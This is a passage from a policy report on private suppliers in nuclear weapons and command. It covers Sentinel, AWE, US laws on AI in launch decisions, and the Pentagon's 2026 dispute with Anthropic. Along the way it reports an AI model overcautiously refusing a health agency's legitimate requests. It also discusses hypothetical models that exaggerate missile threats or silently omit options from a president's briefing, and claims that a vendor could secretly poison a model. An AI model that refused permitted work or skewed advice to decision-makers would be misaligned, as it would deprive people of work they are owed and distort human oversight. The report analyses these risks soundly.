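| Reactor-core factory | Rolls-Royce | Rolls-Royce | 45%, without the cost of constructing its second building | 5.1 years |

Costs rose under both kinds of site ownership, and the ministry was the customer each time. The National Audit Office attributed £647 million of the £1.35 billion total increase to the ministry starting construction before it had settled what it needed or how to build it. The ministry also bore the full cost of overruns because its contracts did not share the financial risk. Shortly after Wallace's 2020 announcement, Tom Plant and Matthew Harries wrote in RUSI's *No Go for GOCO* that the ministry had also lost much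 of its nuclear expertise and relied on staff borrowed from AWE. They warned that changing the owner would not by itself fix this.

### AWE since 2021

The transfer was a limited form of nationalisation. The ministry now owns AWE, but AWE is still a company. It employs the workforce and runs the sites under a contract with the ministry, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses the sites. AWE also has a new chair and board, according to *Atomic Weapons Establishment*, a page from UKGI, the government body that helped arrange the transfer. The private shareholders previously did the board's oversight work. Outside firms still supply specialist help. The trade union Prospect complained in *Transfer of AWE back into public ownership has been a shambles* (2021) that managers had failed to consult staff.

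Plant and Harries had hoped for more openness, because freedom of information law would now apply to AWE and commercial confidentiality would be harder to invoke, but Parliament has so far been disappointed. In *MoD follow-up Spring 2026*, published in June 2026, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee called the ministry's failure to keep records supporting more than £6 billion of assets "completely unacceptable", according to the UK Defence Journal. The problem arose because past AWE spending had gone into the wrong accounting category. Some of that spending dated from 2007, when the consortium was in charge, but the ministry had owned the company for more than three years by the time of the 2024–25 accounts in question. Allison, the journal's editor, reported that the ministry and AWE were reviewing a project ledger worth £6.13 billion.

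The committee complained more broadly that Parliament could not properly examine nuclear spending, which was £10.9 billion in 2024–25, or 18 per cent of the defence budget. UK Defence Journal's *MPs press for scrutiny of rising nuclear spending* reports that members found some programme costs too vague to challenge. Removing the consortium eliminated one reason for secrecy, but the military reasons remain. These findings concern bookkeeping and disclosure, not whether AWE now builds faster or more cheaply than it did under the consortium.

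### Sentinel, lobbying and the profit motive

Missile makers own their factories and designs, so they have more room to pursue profit than the operators of warhead plants. The largest current American example is Sentinel, the missile that is to replace the Minuteman III. The programme also includes the silos and the underground centres from which crews would carry out a launch order, so part of it belongs to the nuclear command network.

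Sentinel had only one bidder. Boeing withdrew from the competition in 2019, complaining that Northrop Grumman had gained an unfair advantage by buying Orbital ATK, one of the two American makers of large solid-fuel rocket motors. In September 2020 the Air Force awarded Northrop a $13.3 billion development contract. Competition for contracts at the warhead sites has been somewhat stronger. NNSA officials told GAO that six competitions since 2015 had each drawn two to five proposals.

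The contractors also had influence in Congress. William Hartung, an analyst at the Center for International Policy, reported in 2021 that Sentinel's main contractors had spent more than $100 million on lobbying during 2019 and 2020. That total covers all of the firms' lobbying, so Sentinel's share cannot be determined from it. Senators from states with missile bases or missile work have their own coalition, and Congress has repeatedly forbidden the Air Force to reduce the number of missiles below 400. Those senators would have reason to protect local jobs even without contractors' donations.

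In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that the cost of each missile had risen by at least 37 per cent. When costs grow that much, the law requires the Pentagon to cancel the programme unless the defense secretary certifies that it is essential and that no cheaper alternative will do. The Pentagon certified the programme in July 2024 and put its cost at $140.9 billion, 81 per cent above the 2020 estimate.

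Defenders of the contractor can cite the Pentagon's explanation. Most of the cost growth came from the silos, the launch centres and the conversion of Minuteman sites, and officials admitted that they had known too little about this ground work when they approved development in 2020. They withdrew that approval and ordered a restructuring. The Air Force had planned to reuse the old silos, but in 2025 it said it would probably have to dig new ones. The government had made these assumptions about its own requirement, and MENSA had gone wrong in much the same way.

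This reply explains the overrun better than the profit motive does. It answers the lobbying less well, because the lobbying affects an earlier decision about whether the country needs new missiles and how many. A supplier's interest does the most harm at that stage, since better testing and stricter auditing come too late to correct it. The equivalent for AI would be a vendor persuading officials that a nuclear task needs a model at all. An independent assessment of the need would address that more directly than a state-owned supplier would, because a state laboratory also has an interest in getting work.

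### From warheads to software

Nobody can separate the effect of public ownership from the effects of other changes. Britain created a new nuclear organisation inside the ministry and renegotiated AWE's contract in 2016, five years before the transfer, and it decided in 2020 to develop a new warhead. Most of the evidence also concerns late buildings and high prices, which auditors can measure. An AI model that made a missile warning look slightly more convincing could do far greater damage that would not appear in the accounts.

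The government can also dismiss a company that runs a warhead site without losing the ability to make warheads, a protection that a buyer of commercial AI would lack. Barela and colleagues estimate that when a site contract changes hands, roughly 70 to 120 senior people at each site must leave or compete for their jobs again. Nearly everyone else stays, and the government keeps the buildings, the nuclear material and the weapon designs. To have the same freedom with an AI model, it would need its own copy, the legal right to keep using and changing it, and staff who knew how.

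## Laws that bar suppliers and laws that reserve the launch decision for humans

Congress has banned certain foreign suppliers from military systems and declared, less firmly, that people must keep control of nuclear launches, but it has not tried to nationalise the companies that make military AI. Most of this law is in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress passes every year to set defence policy. Presidents have also issued directives, but a later president can cancel them. In June 2026 Donald Trump cancelled the strictest public US rule on AI in nuclear decisions.

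### Huawei and ZTE

Section 1656 of the NDAA for fiscal 2018 is the closest that recent American law has come to keeping companies out of nuclear command systems. An early version appeared in the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 2810* (2017) under the title "Security of Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications System from Commercial Dependencies". Despite its broad title, the provision dealt only with Chinese and Russian telecommunications firms, because of fears of cyber attacks, as the Washington Free Beacon reported while the bill was pending.

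Congress first required the defense secretary to certify by the end of 2017 whether the Pentagon relied on such equipment for nuclear deterrence or homeland defense. The nuclear part of the law covers the command network, the missile-warning computers and the plans for keeping the government running after an attack.

A purchase ban followed in December 2018. According to the Federal Register (2019), the Pentagon may not buy equipment, systems or services for these missions, or renew existing contracts for them, if they use the banned telecommunications products. The ban applies only if the product is a "substantial or essential component" of the system or a critical technology within it.

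Congress named two companies, Huawei and ZTE. The ban also covers any firm that the Chinese or Russian government owns, controls or is otherwise connected to, as the law firm Wiley explained in *Update on NDAA FY18 Cyber Provisions*.

The defense secretary can waive the ban, but only case by case and for a single year. The secretary must first certify to Congress that other safeguards will protect the mission and that the Pentagon is already removing the equipment. Only the deputy secretary and the heads of the council that oversees nuclear command can grant a waiver in the secretary's place.

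The Pentagon didn't publish the rule adding the ban to its contracting regulations until 31 December 2019. By then Congress had gone further, banning Huawei and ZTE technology across the government in the fiscal 2019 act because intelligence officials thought China could use it for spying, according to Nextgov's *NDAA Conference* (2018).

A ban like this addresses one danger, an enemy who gains access to a nuclear system through its supplier. It suits telecommunications hardware fairly well, since inspectors can usually find out who made a router. It would not have prevented the false warnings of June 1980, which came from a faulty chip in an American minicomputer.

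### AI from rival states

Section 1532 of the fiscal 2026 act extends the same approach to AI. The act became law on 18 December 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) gives the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of what the section bans. The section also covers other developers with ties to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The Pentagon must remove their AI from its systems, and contractors may not use it on defence contracts. Officials can allow exceptions for purposes such as research and testing.

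Unlike section 1656, this ban applies throughout the Pentagon and gives nuclear systems no special treatment. It covers how contractors do their work, so a company could break the rule by letting an engineer use DeepSeek to write code for a missile-warning system, even if it never installed a DeepSeek product in that system.

A model's origin is harder to trace than a router's. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can copy one and train it further. Suppose a small American company trains a copy on radar data and sells the result under its own name. The Air Force would have to discover where the product came from before lawyers could argue over whether it still counts as Chinese AI. The product's behaviour might not reveal its origin, so the Air Force would need the company's training records.

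Both bans leave the Pentagon free to buy from American companies. But other powers, including those in a 2018 supply chain law, let officials exclude a domestic supplier they consider a danger to government systems.

### A faulty model from an approved supplier

An American company could comply with sections 1656 and 1532 and still sell the Air Force a dangerous model. Even if all the company's engineers held security clearances and none of the code came from a rival state, a model for comparing infrared and radar data could be too quick to interpret several routine rocket launches as the start of an attack.

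Testing might reveal the flaw, and Congress has started to require some. Under section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act, a Pentagon team must develop a standard method for assessing AI models, including their performance and security. The team has until June 2027 to finish the method, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. Basumallik and colleagues see this timetable as a problem because developers release new models many times a year.

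They also question the definition of a major system, which must have at least 500 users a year within the Pentagon. Some of the most powerful systems may have far fewer. Missile warning is a plausible example, because few officers ever judge whether an alert is genuine. A specialised tool for those officers could be exempt from the compulsory assessment required for an office assistant that thousands of staff use to draft emails.

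Section 1513 of the same act addresses tampering by requiring the Pentagon to set security standards for contractors that develop or host AI. The standards cover dangers such as disloyal employees and corrupted training data. Officials must weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Basumallik and colleagues expect them to favour speed, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in January 2026 that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

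Sections 1533 and 1513 both set conditions on private companies' participation, but Congress wrote them for military AI in general. A missile-warning model needs a much lower false-alarm rate than a model that predicts when a truck will need new brakes, and neither section specifies a rate for either model.

### The rule on informing the president

President Biden's administration restricted what AI could do, whoever supplied it. In October 2024 Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25, on AI in national security, and his officials published a framework of more detailed rules alongside it. Liang (2024), in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, quotes the nuclear rule, which barred agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

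The framework let agencies seek annual waivers from the safeguards it required for other sensitive uses of AI, but not from the nuclear rule. The American Civil Liberties Union complained that the policy mostly let agencies decide for themselves how to reduce risks, but the nuclear rule was one of the exceptions.

"Executing" a decision covers composing, authenticating and carrying out the order. "Informing" it covers providing the warning, judging whether the warning is genuine and listing the options. Commanders most want to use AI for these informing tasks. If the framework had covered only execution, the Pentagon could have automated every step before the president's decision.

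Under the actual rule, a model could still have compared satellite readings with radar tracks and estimated the chance that an attack was real, but an officer would then have had to assess the estimate. The Air Force would have broken the rule if it had sent the estimate to the president's screen without anyone checking it first.

The rule set no minimum for what that officer had to do. An officer who had one minute to approve an assessment and could not see the sensor data would still formally be in the loop. The rule's scope also depended heavily on the meaning of "critical". A missile warning would clearly qualify. A monthly intelligence report on another country's submarines might not, even though it could shape what a president believes when a crisis begins.

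The framework was more lenient about ordinary intelligence, where analysts could issue reports based solely on AI output if they gave readers sufficient warning. This warning was similar to the disclosure Shanahan wants for work on nuclear options.

### The June 2026 rescission

On 5 June 2026, Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds the earlier memorandum "and associated guidance". That guidance almost certainly includes the framework, because Biden's memorandum had called for it. The new memorandum does not contain the word "nuclear" and is mostly about adopting commercial AI faster and preventing suppliers from disabling it.

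Some of the memorandum's wording still supports human control. Trump told the Pentagon to adopt AI systems that respect the chain of command, which the memorandum defines as a succession of individuals. A system that launched a missile on its own authority would be hard to reconcile with that definition. Commanders and agency heads also remain accountable for ensuring that AI use complies with privacy and civil liberties law. But nothing in the public text would stop a model from giving the president information that no human had checked.

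A secret rule may have replaced the framework. Trump ordered a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues", due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. Nuclear command would be an obvious subject for it, but outsiders cannot tell whether the annex repeats Biden's rule, weakens it or leaves the subject out.

Even if the annex is strict and can control what American officers do, it is classified, so it cannot reassure a foreign government that has never read it. An AI company without access to the annex also cannot design a product to meet it.

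### The limits that remain

Without the framework, the main public American rule on AI in nuclear command is section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 act. Congress declared it "the policy of the United States" that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It gave three examples of safeguards: the functioning of the weapons, the checks that an order comes from the proper authorities, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use requires "positive human actions".

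This is a statement of policy that uses the word "should". Members of Congress can question officials who depart from it, but it carries no penalty and does not cut off money for a system that violates it. It is also narrower than Biden's rule because it covers how a decision is carried out but not the information the president bases it on. A model that misclassified a satellite launch as an attack would not obviously compromise any of the three safeguards.

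Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* describes the provision more generously, as permitting AI in early warning and strategic communications while ensuring that humans authorise nuclear use. Encode is an advocacy group that helped to develop the provision. The permission seems to come mainly from what Congress left out of its policy statement, and "ensuring" is too strong because the statement uses "should". Encode does have a good case that this was the first American law on the subject.

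The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik and colleagues cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a person can exercise this judgment by assessing the situation and deploying a weapon that then operates without manual control. Senior officials normally review such a weapon before development and again before use, but the deputy defense secretary can waive the reviews for an urgent military need. The fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days.

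Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. Even a strict new version would be a poor substitute for the framework's nuclear rule if it still applied only to weapons, because it would not cover software that interprets a warning or drafts a briefing.

The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 act would make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that the extension would be a "big change". If it applied to nuclear plans as well as conventional ones, it would cover planning, one of the five functions of nuclear command, but not missile warning.

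### The fiscal 2027 bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its own draft on 10 June 2026, five days after Trump's memorandum. The draft flatly prohibits using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Three Democrats and a Republican had sought a similar ban in 2023. The committee's Republican majority accepted the new text, which came largely from a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

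The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons, which would have been much more disruptive than a ban on AI launch decisions. Machine learning already helps process images for nuclear targeting, so a broad ban could have stopped existing work and hurt the companies involved. A ban on AI launch decisions changes little for the Pentagon, because its commanders have said repeatedly that they do not want AI to make those decisions.

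Other parts of the draft could affect systems that support nuclear decisions, depending on how widely the Pentagon applied them. Operators of autonomous weapons and military AI would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that systems worked in realistic conditions, although the administration had proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. The Pentagon would also have to record failures and near misses. NORAD had not kept such records of false computer data before June 1980.

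The committee approved the whole bill by 18 votes to 9, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026). Gillibrand voted against it, as did Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly, who had each introduced proposals on military AI. All three may have objected to parts of the bill other than its AI provisions, since it also authorised two new types of nuclear weapon.

Progress slowed on 23 July, when the Senate's leaders withdrew a motion to take up the bill (BillTrack50, 2026). According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), the full House had passed its version by mid-October, but the Senate still had only its committee's version.

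Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that both chambers released new versions of the defence act on 8 December. The House committee called its text final. But Smith's *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026) reports that the Senate wanted to combine the act with other legislation, including money to keep the government open. The launch ban was therefore still a proposal on that date. It will bind the Pentagon only if it is in the text that both chambers pass and the president signs.

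### Pledges between governments

Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed the same principle in Lima on 16 November 2024. Liang describes them as renewing a commitment to keep a human in the loop. According to the more specific American account, the two leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That wording doesn't cover the warnings and advice that lead to the decision.

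The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise in 2022, in a paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to keep humans in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The American Nuclear Posture Review of that year and Biden's 2024 framework used almost the same phrase. Now that the framework has been rescinded, no public American regulation puts the "informing" part of that promise into effect.

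Russia, the fifth recognised power, had made no comparable pledge by the time of the Lima meeting. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. More than 110 states voted for it, fewer than ten voted against, including the United States and Russia, and over 40 abstained. Such resolutions do not bind states, and the American vote shows that a government can favour human control and still reject an international text about it.

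None of these pledges includes inspections, which would be difficult to design. A government could show inspectors the officer who turns the launch key, but it would be very unlikely to let a rival examine the software used to detect an attack. The pledges also do not restrict suppliers, so a state could honour all of them and still buy its entire warning system from private companies.

### How the rules would apply to five cases

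The table applies three kinds of rule to invented cases. It treats the 2024 framework as if it were still in force and the Senate committee's launch ban as if it had become law.

| Case | Supplier bans (sections 1656 and 1532) | 2024 framework | Senate launch ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei equipment is an essential part of a missile-warning link | Forbidden | Allowed, if people still assess the warning | Allowed |
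| An American company's model exaggerates a threat, and an officer approves its assessment | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The same model sends its assessment to the president with no officer in between | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| An American company's model writes the president's briefing, and an aide approves it | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| An American company's model decides to launch a missile | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

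The briefing is the hardest case. Suppose the model receives a missile warning and produces a single page with three options, ranking immediate retaliation first. It omits the option of waiting four minutes for a second radar to confirm the attack, because the plans in its training data rarely included waiting. An aide finds no mistake in the page and gives it to the president, who chooses the first option. Both functional limits are satisfied, because a human approved the briefing and a human made the decision, but the model's omission may have determined the outcome.

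A rule that dealt with this would have to govern what the briefing contains and how staff prepare it. It might forbid software from ranking options, or require every briefing to show where the sensors disagree. It might also require that the aide have the original data and enough time to read them. Barring companies altogether would exclude this model, but a model from a government laboratory could leave out the same option.

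## The Pentagon's removal of Anthropic from its systems

Supply chain laws let the Pentagon exclude American companies as well as foreign ones. In March 2026 it used two of these laws against Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, after the company refused to drop two limits on military use. The dispute is the main public evidence about vendor control, a supplier's power to restrict, change or withdraw a product once the government depends on it.

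### Two limits and an "any lawful use" clause

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using a national security version called Claude Gov. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out this history, most of it undisputed. Anthropic's usage policy, its rules on what customers may do with a model, was looser for the Pentagon than for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that select and attack people without human control.

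For two years the Pentagon accepted both limits. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's contracts for AI services include "any lawful use" language. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

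Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both limits. He argued that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do with data about Americans, and that Claude was not reliable enough to operate weapons without human control. The Pentagon's spokesman replied that the department had no interest in either use, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, which carries Washington Post reporting. The department objected to a supplier having the final say.

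Neither limit mentioned nuclear weapons. The ban on autonomous warfare would presumably have stopped Claude from launching a nuclear missile by itself, but the Pentagon's own policy already ruled that out. A senior official told the Post that a human remained in the loop on all decisions about whether to use nuclear weapons. Anthropic's limits would not obviously have stopped Claude from summarising a missile warning or ranking a president's options, as long as a person made the decision.

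An "any lawful use" clause restricts how a model is used only as much as the law does. Biden's rule on informing the president was still in force in February 2026, but Trump rescinded it in June. If such a clause treats presidential rules as law, a president can widen a model's permitted uses without changing the contract or consulting the company.

### The missile question

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, raised the subject of nuclear attack in the negotiations with a hypothetical question. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) dates the exchange to early December 2025. In its version, Michael described hypersonic missiles heading for the United States that Claude could help stop, and asked whether Anthropic would refuse because of its limit on autonomous weapons. People familiar with the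 administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's account differs on the date and the missile, citing a defence official who placed the meeting in January and described a single intercontinental ballistic missile. The official, an opponent in the negotiations, paraphrased Amodei's answer as "You could call us and we'd work it out".

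Anthropic called the account "patently false" in both reports. Its spokesman told Albergotti that every version of the contract language Anthropic had proposed would have allowed Claude to support missile defence. On 24 February, Amodei repeated to Hegseth that the military could use Claude to automate missile defence.

Michael later wrote in a declaration to the California court that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to one of its limits. This supports the December date, but the passage Lin quoted does not mention missiles, and Michael was the lead negotiator and wrote the memo that labelled Anthropic a risk.

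The accounts may be partly compatible. Anthropic's leaders could have offered written terms that covered missile defence and suggested a telephone call for cases the contract did not foresee. The two sides' emails, including drafts of the contract, are in the court's public record and are better evidence of what Anthropic offered than either side's memory of a conversation.

Requiring the telephone call would have been indefensible, because a missile warning leaves so few minutes to act. But Anthropic could not have enforced the requirement. Lin found that Anthropic's usage policy was purely contractual, and that the company could neither see how the Pentagon was using Claude nor shut down a model already installed. An officer who used Claude against an incoming missile without asking anyone would have risked a contract dispute afterwards.

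The model's training could have caused more trouble during the attack itself. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a commercial version of Claude that refused some of its requests, apparently because they resembled dangerous ones. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A model that refused to discuss missile trajectories would similarly fail an officer, even if the contract allowed the use. Testing before installation might reveal such refusals.

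### The designation and the order to remove Claude

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing goods the country needs, to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced that Anthropic would be designated a supply chain risk. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no law authorised this ban on commercial dealings.

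The formal finding followed on 3 March. It rested on a four-page memo by Michael, dated the previous day, which raised several complaints:

- Anthropic's terms restricted military operations more than the law did.
- The company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war.
- Anthropic had wanted an approval role in operational decisions and had become hostile in the press.
- One of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

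The last complaint concerned the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. The military had used Claude through Palantir, and an Anthropic employee asked Palantir about Claude's role in the raid. According to Albergotti, Palantir told the Pentagon about the question. Anthropic denied having expressed concern, and Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object. Michael identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop the operation.

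Soon afterwards, senior military leaders received an order to remove Anthropic's products. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* dates the order to 6 March, but Lin's ruling dates it to 5 March. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days to comply, or until 2 September if counted from 6 March. The order covered systems including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors had the same period to stop using Anthropic's products on Pentagon work.

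Only Davies could grant an exemption, and only for mission-critical activities that directly supported national security operations and had no workable alternative. The unit requesting it also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. A nuclear command post that depended on Claude might have qualified, so the order could have left Claude in place where it was hardest to replace.

The court case made it less clear how far the removal extended to contractors. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that, according to Justice Department lawyers, one of the two designations would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. The Pentagon could still forbid that by other means, and Davies's order appeared to do so. Congress's ban on DeepSeek is stricter than the designation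 as those lawyers described it, because the ban expressly covers the tools contractors use on defence work.

### What is known about Claude in nuclear systems

Davies's order does not show that Claude was running in a nuclear command system. Officials may order a product removed from a whole category of systems as a precaution, because they may not know where every contractor has used it.

The military's known uses of Claude were mostly in intelligence and planning. Anthropic told the Post that the Pentagon had used Claude to analyse intelligence, plan operations and conduct cyberwarfare. A source told CBS News that Claude's main task was to sift intelligence reports, find patterns in them and summarise the results. The military was also using it in the war with Iran. None of these accounts describes Claude being used in missile warning or in the system that transmits launch orders.

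Anthropic's clearest connection to nuclear weapons was through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads. After Trump's order, the NNSA told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI, and it issued stop-work orders to the company. These orders are good evidence that Claude was used in some of the agency's work, but weak evidence about whether it was used in nuclear command, which the agency does not run.

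Claude could also have influenced a nuclear decision from outside the command network, through the kind of intelligence work that worried Shanahan. Every other model that analysts use could still influence a decision this way if one supplier's model were removed from systems labelled "nuclear".

### The California ruling

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Congress had given the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sole jurisdiction over one of them. Anthropic therefore sued in two courts. Lin's court in California heard the challenge to the designation under the older law, section 3252 of the military code. On 26 March she temporarily blocked that designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims but rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

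Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as a law about covert acts such as hacking. Anthropic had stated its terms openly, and she found no reason to suspect that it would secretly sabotage Claude.

Technical evidence was important to that conclusion. Anthropic's staff testified that a Claude model does not change once installed and that the company cannot access, alter or disable it. To update Claude, the Pentagon has to replace the whole model, after its own staff and outside cloud companies have tested the new one. The government offered no evidence against this.

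Its argument changed as a result. On 17 March Michael had declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His second declaration, a week later, dropped that claim and focused on updates. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might deliver a new model that it had secretly "poisoned", or trained to misbehave. Lin replied that many defence suppliers could do something similar and that the Pentagon controlled when it installed each new model.

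She also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps that the statute, its own regulations or the Constitution required:

- Hegseth had to explain to Congress which less drastic measures he had considered, but his letters contained no such discussion.
- The under secretary for intelligence was supposed to assess the risk, but Michael did it while negotiating with the company.
- The Constitution's guarantee of due process entitled Anthropic to a chance to answer before the designation took effect, and it received none.

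On free speech, Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. In his memo, Michael repeatedly cited the company's statements to the press as grounds for distrust. On 4 March, after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Government agencies later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for cybersecurity. Lin thought this behaviour was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

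A government may worry about a supplier precisely because it badly needs the product. Hegseth's threat to force Anthropic to keep supplying Claude fits that fear of dependence quite well. It fits the legal label much less well, because section 3252 requires an adversary who might subvert a system, and a difficult supplier doesn't meet that requirement.

Lin did not require the Pentagon to keep buying Claude. Officials could still end their contracts with Anthropic lawfully and choose another supplier.

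### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The other designation relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

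The 2018 law defines supply chain risk more broadly, as the danger that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product to deny or disrupt its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that manipulation did not require a bad motive. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the judges defined "manipulate" as to arrange, operate or control something skilfully, and "deny" as to decline to grant or allow.

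Under those definitions, a company that trains a model not to perform certain tasks is manipulating it to deny a function. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant. When Anthropic said it had no remote switch, the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in every new version, and that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber".

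Katsas also accepted Hegseth's operational concern. He wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models with too many constraints shutting down and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Lin had found no evidence that Anthropic could shut down an installed Claude model. Katsas's wording could also cover a model that refuses a task because of its training, which is a more realistic danger.

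Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of "manipulate". She read it as covering only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, because the words around it in the statute describe hostile acts, such as sabotage and malicious additions. She did not think Congress had meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of terms the government disliked. She warned that, under the majority's reading, the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

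Henderson's reading seems closer to the purpose of a law against compromised supply chains. The majority's reading has some support in the text, because Congress wrote "maliciously" before one of the listed acts but not before "manipulate". However, the majority's definition of manipulation describes ordinary AI development. Every developer trains its models to do some things and decline others, so under that definition officials would have grounds to exclude almost any developer.

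The table compares the two rulings.

| Question | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Which law applied? | Section 3252 | The 2018 supply chain act |
| Who can create the risk? | An adversary | Any person |
| Does the supplier need a hostile purpose? | Yes | No |
| Do model updates justify exclusion? | No, because the Pentagon tests and approves each one | Yes, because Anthropic shapes each version |
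| Did officials have to consider milder measures? | Yes, and they gave no sign of having done so | Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over reviewing every use |
| Did the lack of advance notice matter? | Yes, it violated Anthropic's rights | No, because Anthropic later had a chance to respond and failed to change the decision |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
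| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Some of these differences follow from the wording of the laws. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The disagreement about motive is harder to reconcile, since both courts examined the same officials' conduct over the same few weeks. Lin relied heavily on Trump's and Hegseth's posts and on the references to the press in Michael's memo. The majority thought the refusal of a contract term was enough to explain the decision.

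Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a thin basis for a forecast. The designation under the 2018 act remains in force unless a court intervenes.

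### Trump's rules for AI suppliers

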